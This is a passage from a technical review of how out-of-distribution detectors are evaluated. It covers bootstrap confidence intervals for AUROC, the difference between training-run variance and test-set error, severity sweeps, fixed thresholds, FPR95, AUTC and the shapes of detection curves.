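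The formula applies only when nothing has shifted. For other AUROCs, researchers often estimate the uncertainty with a bootstrap. *The Signal in the Noise* (2026), for example, redraws the test inputs at random 10,000 times, with repeats allowed, and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the resulting AUROCs. Such ranges can be wide. In *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark for detecting false statements by language models, one detector's AUROC of 59.5 has a range of 51.2 to 66.9. DeLong's formula, the main alternative, is faster, but *An unbiased rank-based estimator of the Mann-Whitney variance* (2024) shows that its variance estimate can be too high or too low in small samples, depending partly on how many scores are tied.

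A comparison of two detectors on the same images should use the same resampled images for both. Much of the chance variation then cancels, because a hard set of images tends to lower both detectors' results. *TriScore* (2026) used this method to compare a new detector with GEN on images altered to fool a classifier. On one network, the new detector led by only 0.44 points, but the range for the difference, 0.07 to 0.82, excluded zero.

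Each redraw should treat related inputs as one unit. In the brain-scan experiment, each child supplied three slices, so the unit should be the child. For edited X-rays, the unit should be the original image and all its edited copies. The formula above will usually overstate the error for these X-rays, because the same patients appear in both groups being compared. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies the same principle to software agents that learn by trial and error, counting each of ten separately trained agents as one observation, however many time steps it produces.

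### Why repeated training runs miss this error

Many papers give an AUROC with a plus-or-minus figure that comes from training the network several times. Usually every run uses the same test images. The AUROC for training run $s$ and test set $T$ can be written as

$$\text{AUROC}_{s,T}=\theta+a_s+b_T+e_{s,T}$$

where $\theta$ is the long-run average, $a_s$ is the effect of the training run, $b_T$ is the luck of the test images, and $e_{s,T}$ is whatever is particular to that run on those images. The spread over runs reflects $a_s$ and $e_{s,T}$. The luck of the test images is the same in every run, so it doesn't appear in the spread at all. Training a hundred networks would only give a very precise result for the same 200 photographs.

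On Park and colleagues' reviews from 2006, the Mahalanobis detector with modified training scored 51.4, with a standard deviation of 0.1 over five runs. The sampling error from the 3,000 later reviews alone is about 0.5 points, five times that standard deviation.

In other cases, training runs add more variation than the sample of test inputs. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports tests of a language model on 1,000 questions. The sampling error was ±3.4 percentage points, but retraining the model with different random seeds produced about twice as much variation. One error can't be used to estimate the other, so a study should report both, or resample test inputs and training runs together.

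The spread over runs can also exaggerate how much networks differ. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) found that ordinary image classifiers trained with different seeds can differ noticeably on a test set while being almost equally accurate on the wider population of images. Each network makes its own scattered mistakes, which belong to the term $e_{s,T}$. One exception was test data that had shifted from the training data, so differences between runs at high severities may be real. An operator who trains one network can't assume it will match the published average.

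### What an average over severities hides

Dua and colleagues summarize each detector by its average AUROC over all 20 brightness levels. With the gender classifier, the Mahalanobis detector averages 82.1 overall but only 61.9 over the six shifted levels from 0.4 to 1.6. The nine levels from 2.5 upwards average 97.2 and contribute more than half of the overall average. Extending the sweep to a brightness factor of 10 would probably raise the average further without improving the detector.

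The choice of levels can also change which detector scores higher. With the age-prediction network, the deep ensemble averages 77.8 over the whole sweep, compared with 72.2 for TAP-MOS, a clustering method that Dua and colleagues built for comparison. At levels between 0.4 and 1.6, TAP-MOS leads by 58.1 to 52.7. The overall average does not show this lead, which is uncertain because TAP-MOS's results varied widely from run to run.

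An average can also hide differences between networks. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) compared 21 detectors on many image classifiers and measured how much each factor contributed to the variation in AUROC. When the analysis excluded the outliers most similar to the training data, the share due to particular pairings of classifier and detector rose to 33%. Nearly every pairing had scored badly on those outliers, which masked how much the choice of pairing mattered on the others.

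It is safest to publish the full curve. If readers need one number, the smallest severity at which the AUROC reaches a stated level is easier to interpret than an average. On brightened images in Dua and colleagues' sweep, the Mahalanobis detector reaches an AUROC of 75 at a brightness factor of about 1.75, and MSP reaches it at about 3.8. This threshold severity resembles the failure point of a classifier, and adding more extreme levels to the sweep doesn't change it. If the operator can estimate how often each severity will occur, an average weighted by those frequencies is another option.

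### What AUROC hides at a threshold

AUROC averages over all thresholds, but an operator has to choose one. For one-year-old faces, ODIN has an AUROC of 90.7 but catches only 47.5% of them at the threshold that lets 95% of ordinary faces pass. If 1% of incoming photographs showed one-year-olds, then out of 1,000 photographs the detector would catch about five of them and raise about 50 false alarms, so only about 9% of its alarms would be correct.

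AUROC and catch rate can move in opposite directions along one sweep. From ages 12–14 to age 1, MSP's AUROC rises from 76.1 to 80.7 while its catch rate falls from 19.2% to 12.7%. The two measures can also rank detectors differently. On X-rays at a brightness factor of 0.2, Mahalanobis has a higher AUROC than ODIN (93.7 against 89.1) but a lower average catch rate (50.2% against 59.3%). The catch rates vary widely between training runs, so neither reversal is certain.

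False alarms per hour are often easier to judge than percentages. *Benchmark AUC Is Not Deployable Reliability* (2026) tested detectors of unusual events in surveillance video, with thresholds set to catch 90% of the unusual frames. The detectors raised a median of 26,406 false alarms an hour when the training and test videos came from the same collection, and 32,456 when the videos came from different ones. An hour of video at ten frames a second has 36,000 frames, so flagging nine in ten at random would produce about 32,400 false alarms.

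#### One threshold for the whole sweep

Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, object that tests often choose a new threshold for each set of outliers, which no operator can do. They recommend choosing one threshold from ordinary data, or from outliers that play no part in the final test, and keeping it throughout. In their results, ODIN missed 18.5% of house-number pictures and wrongly flagged 18.5% of ordinary images when the threshold was chosen for those pictures. With a threshold that let 95% of ordinary images pass, it missed 50.9% of the house-number pictures, although the AUROC was 89.9 in both cases.

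A severity sweep can use a single threshold, set once and then checked by measuring the false-alarm rate on fresh inputs at severity zero. With 200 inputs and a 5% target, anything from about 4 to 16 false alarms would be unremarkable.

FPR95, a common measure, has two definitions that set the threshold differently. *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs* (2025) defines it as the share of outliers accepted as ordinary when the threshold accepts 95% of ordinary inputs. Other studies, including *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), set the threshold to catch 95% of outliers and report the share of ordinary inputs flagged. Suppose scores are normally distributed, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 for ordinary inputs, and a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2 for shifted ones. FPR95 is then 43% under the first definition and 90% under the second. The second definition also resets the threshold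 at every severity, so it doesn't show how a detector with a fixed threshold would perform.

Humblot-Renaux and colleagues also propose a new measure, the area under the threshold curve (AUTC), which requires scores between 0 and 1. AUTC is the average of the areas under two curves, one showing the share of ordinary inputs flagged at each threshold and the other showing the share of outliers missed. Lower is better. Detectors that leave a wide gap between the two groups' scores get a lower AUTC, which is useful because a slightly misplaced threshold will then cause few extra errors.

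The first area is equal to the average ordinary score, $\bar s_{\text{in}}$, and the second is one minus the average outlier score, $\bar s_{\text{out}}$. The measure therefore simplifies to

$$\text{AUTC}=\frac{1+\bar s_{\text{in}}-\bar s_{\text{out}}}{2}$$

AUTC depends only on the two averages, so a detector that makes more mistakes can get a better score. In Humblot-Renaux and colleagues' own results on pictures from Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, the SNGP method had the better AUTC, 26.4% compared with 33.6% for ODIN. But at the threshold that let 95% of ordinary images pass, SNGP missed 14.1% of the outliers, while ODIN missed 4.3%.

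AUTC is also awkward for severity sweeps because Mahalanobis distances have no upper limit and must be rescaled to fit between 0 and 1. If the largest distance in the sweep becomes 1, adding one extreme severity changes the AUTC at every other level. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues acknowledge that AUTC is sensitive to such transformations and advise also reporting results at a fixed threshold. For a sweep, results at a single fixed threshold are more useful than AUTC.

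#### False alarms among human writers

A fixed threshold matters even more when the ordinary inputs shift. In *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with 355 million parameters to tell machine-written text from human writing. They trained it on nine kinds of text, such as news summaries and restaurant reviews, and tested it on a tenth, repeating this until each kind had been held out once. The average AUROC was 93.4, compared with 98.2 when training and test data covered the same kinds of text. The share of machine text caught at a 1% false-alarm rate fell further, from 80.1% to 58.8%.

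Neither figure shows how bad the false alarms were. The network gave 60.4% of the human texts from unfamiliar domains at least a 95% probability of being machine-written. The AUROC could stay high because most machine texts scored even higher. If every human text scores 0.96 and every machine text 0.99, the AUROC is 100, but a threshold of 0.95 misclassifies every human text as machine-written.

The catch rate at 1% false alarms also hides part of this problem, because it assumes the threshold has been reset for the new domain. The new threshold has to be above nearly all the human scores there, and finding it takes labelled human writing from that domain. If a school kept its old threshold, its false-alarm rate could exceed 1%. A sweep of this kind should therefore plot the false-alarm rate at the original threshold for each severity.

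For drift over time, the delay before the first alarm also matters. *OOD-RL-Bench* reports that a detector of changes in an agent's surroundings can separate normal from abnormal moments well and still be slow to cross its threshold. It recommends deciding in advance whether ranking, false alarms or speed matters most.

### Must a good curve rise steadily?

Dua and colleagues expect a reliable detector to show a steady rise, and Park and colleagues present it as a benefit of their modified training. This expectation makes sense when the shift damages the image. If each step removes more detail, a detector that catches mild damage and misses severe damage fails where users most need it, as Monte Carlo dropout did on washed-out X-rays. A steady curve also lets an operator say that the detector responds to everything beyond a certain severity.

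Steady rises are common in such tests. *Possibilistic Predictive Uncertainty for Deep Learning* (2026) compares seven methods on CIFAR-10 photographs at five severities of corruption, and every method's area under the precision-recall curve rises at every step. For plain confidence, it rises from 56.4 to 75.0. These figures are averages over 19 kinds of corruption, so the scores for some kinds can fall even as the average rises. DisCoPatch did worse on heavily compressed pictures than on lightly compressed ones.

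With natural attributes, the inputs may not become steadily more unusual as the attribute shifts. The Mahalanobis detector's AUROC on book reviews fell from 2007 to 2009, which may reflect how the reviews actually changed. Some attributes also return to where they started. Rotating a picture by 360 degrees gives the original picture, and a detector trained on street scenes from January should respond most in summer and less by December.

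Sampling error can also make a steady rise look uneven. If the true AUROC rises by one point between two neighbouring ages, each with 200 different faces, the observed AUROC would still fall more than a third of the time. An AUROC near the maximum of 100 also has little room to rise.

A detector's score can also rise smoothly for the wrong reason. The score of a detector that responded only to the age of the camera would probably rise steadily in a sweep over years, even if the subject of the photographs never changed.

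Steadiness is particularly misleading for ranking detectors on unrelated datasets. Dua and colleagues tried this with four sets of outliers for ImageNet. They judged from example pictures and a two-dimensional plot that images of textures were the farthest from ImageNet, and expected a reliable detector to score higher on textures than on the other sets. Only TAPUDD and Mahalanobis did, so Dua and colleagues called the other detectors less reliable. But one of these, MOS, had an AUROC of 81.3 on textures and between 89 and 98 on the other three sets, while Mahalanobis scored 75.0 on textures and below 70 on the rest. MOS was better on all four sets and failed the test only because it scored even higher on the sets they had judged closer to ImageNet.

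A fall in the curve is therefore worth investigating when the same images appear at every severity and the drop is larger than its error. TAP-MOS with the age network is a good candidate, because its AUROC falls from 70.7 at a brightness factor of 0.4 to 57.8 for completely black images, which contain no hand.

### Reading the shape of a curve

A detector's scores can change with severity even when its AUROC curve stays flat near 50. *Wilcoxon-Mann-Whitney Test of No Group Discrimination* (2025) stresses that two groups of scores can have an AUROC of 50 and still have different distributions. Suppose ordinary scores have a standard deviation of 1 and a shift raises it to 3 without moving the mean. The AUROC stays at 50, but a threshold that flags 5% of ordinary inputs now flags 29% of shifted ones. Plotting the scores at a few severities would reveal this change.

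A curve far below 50 means the detector separates the groups but ranks them the wrong way round. The most extreme case so far is Lee and colleagues' DART, whose AUROC fell to 0.29 when the familiar images were much more corrupted than the new ones.

One-sided curves sometimes come from the choice of unit, but not always. With the age network, TAPUDD scores 57.8 at a brightness factor of 1.2 and 49.2 at 0.8, even though the two changes are nearly equal as ratios. It responds to darkening only at factors of about 0.4 and below.

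| Shape | What it suggests | What it does not prove |
|---|---|---|
| Flat near 50 | The attribute doesn't move the score up or down overall | That the scores are unchanged, or that the classifier is still accurate |
| Late-rising | Small shifts are lost in ordinary variation, or the data changed abruptly | That the early shifts are harmless |
| Below chance | Shifted inputs look more ordinary to the detector, or the score has the wrong sign | That reversing the score would work for another shift |
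| One-sided | The detector responds to change in one direction only, at least at first | That change in the other direction is harmless, or that no detector could find it |
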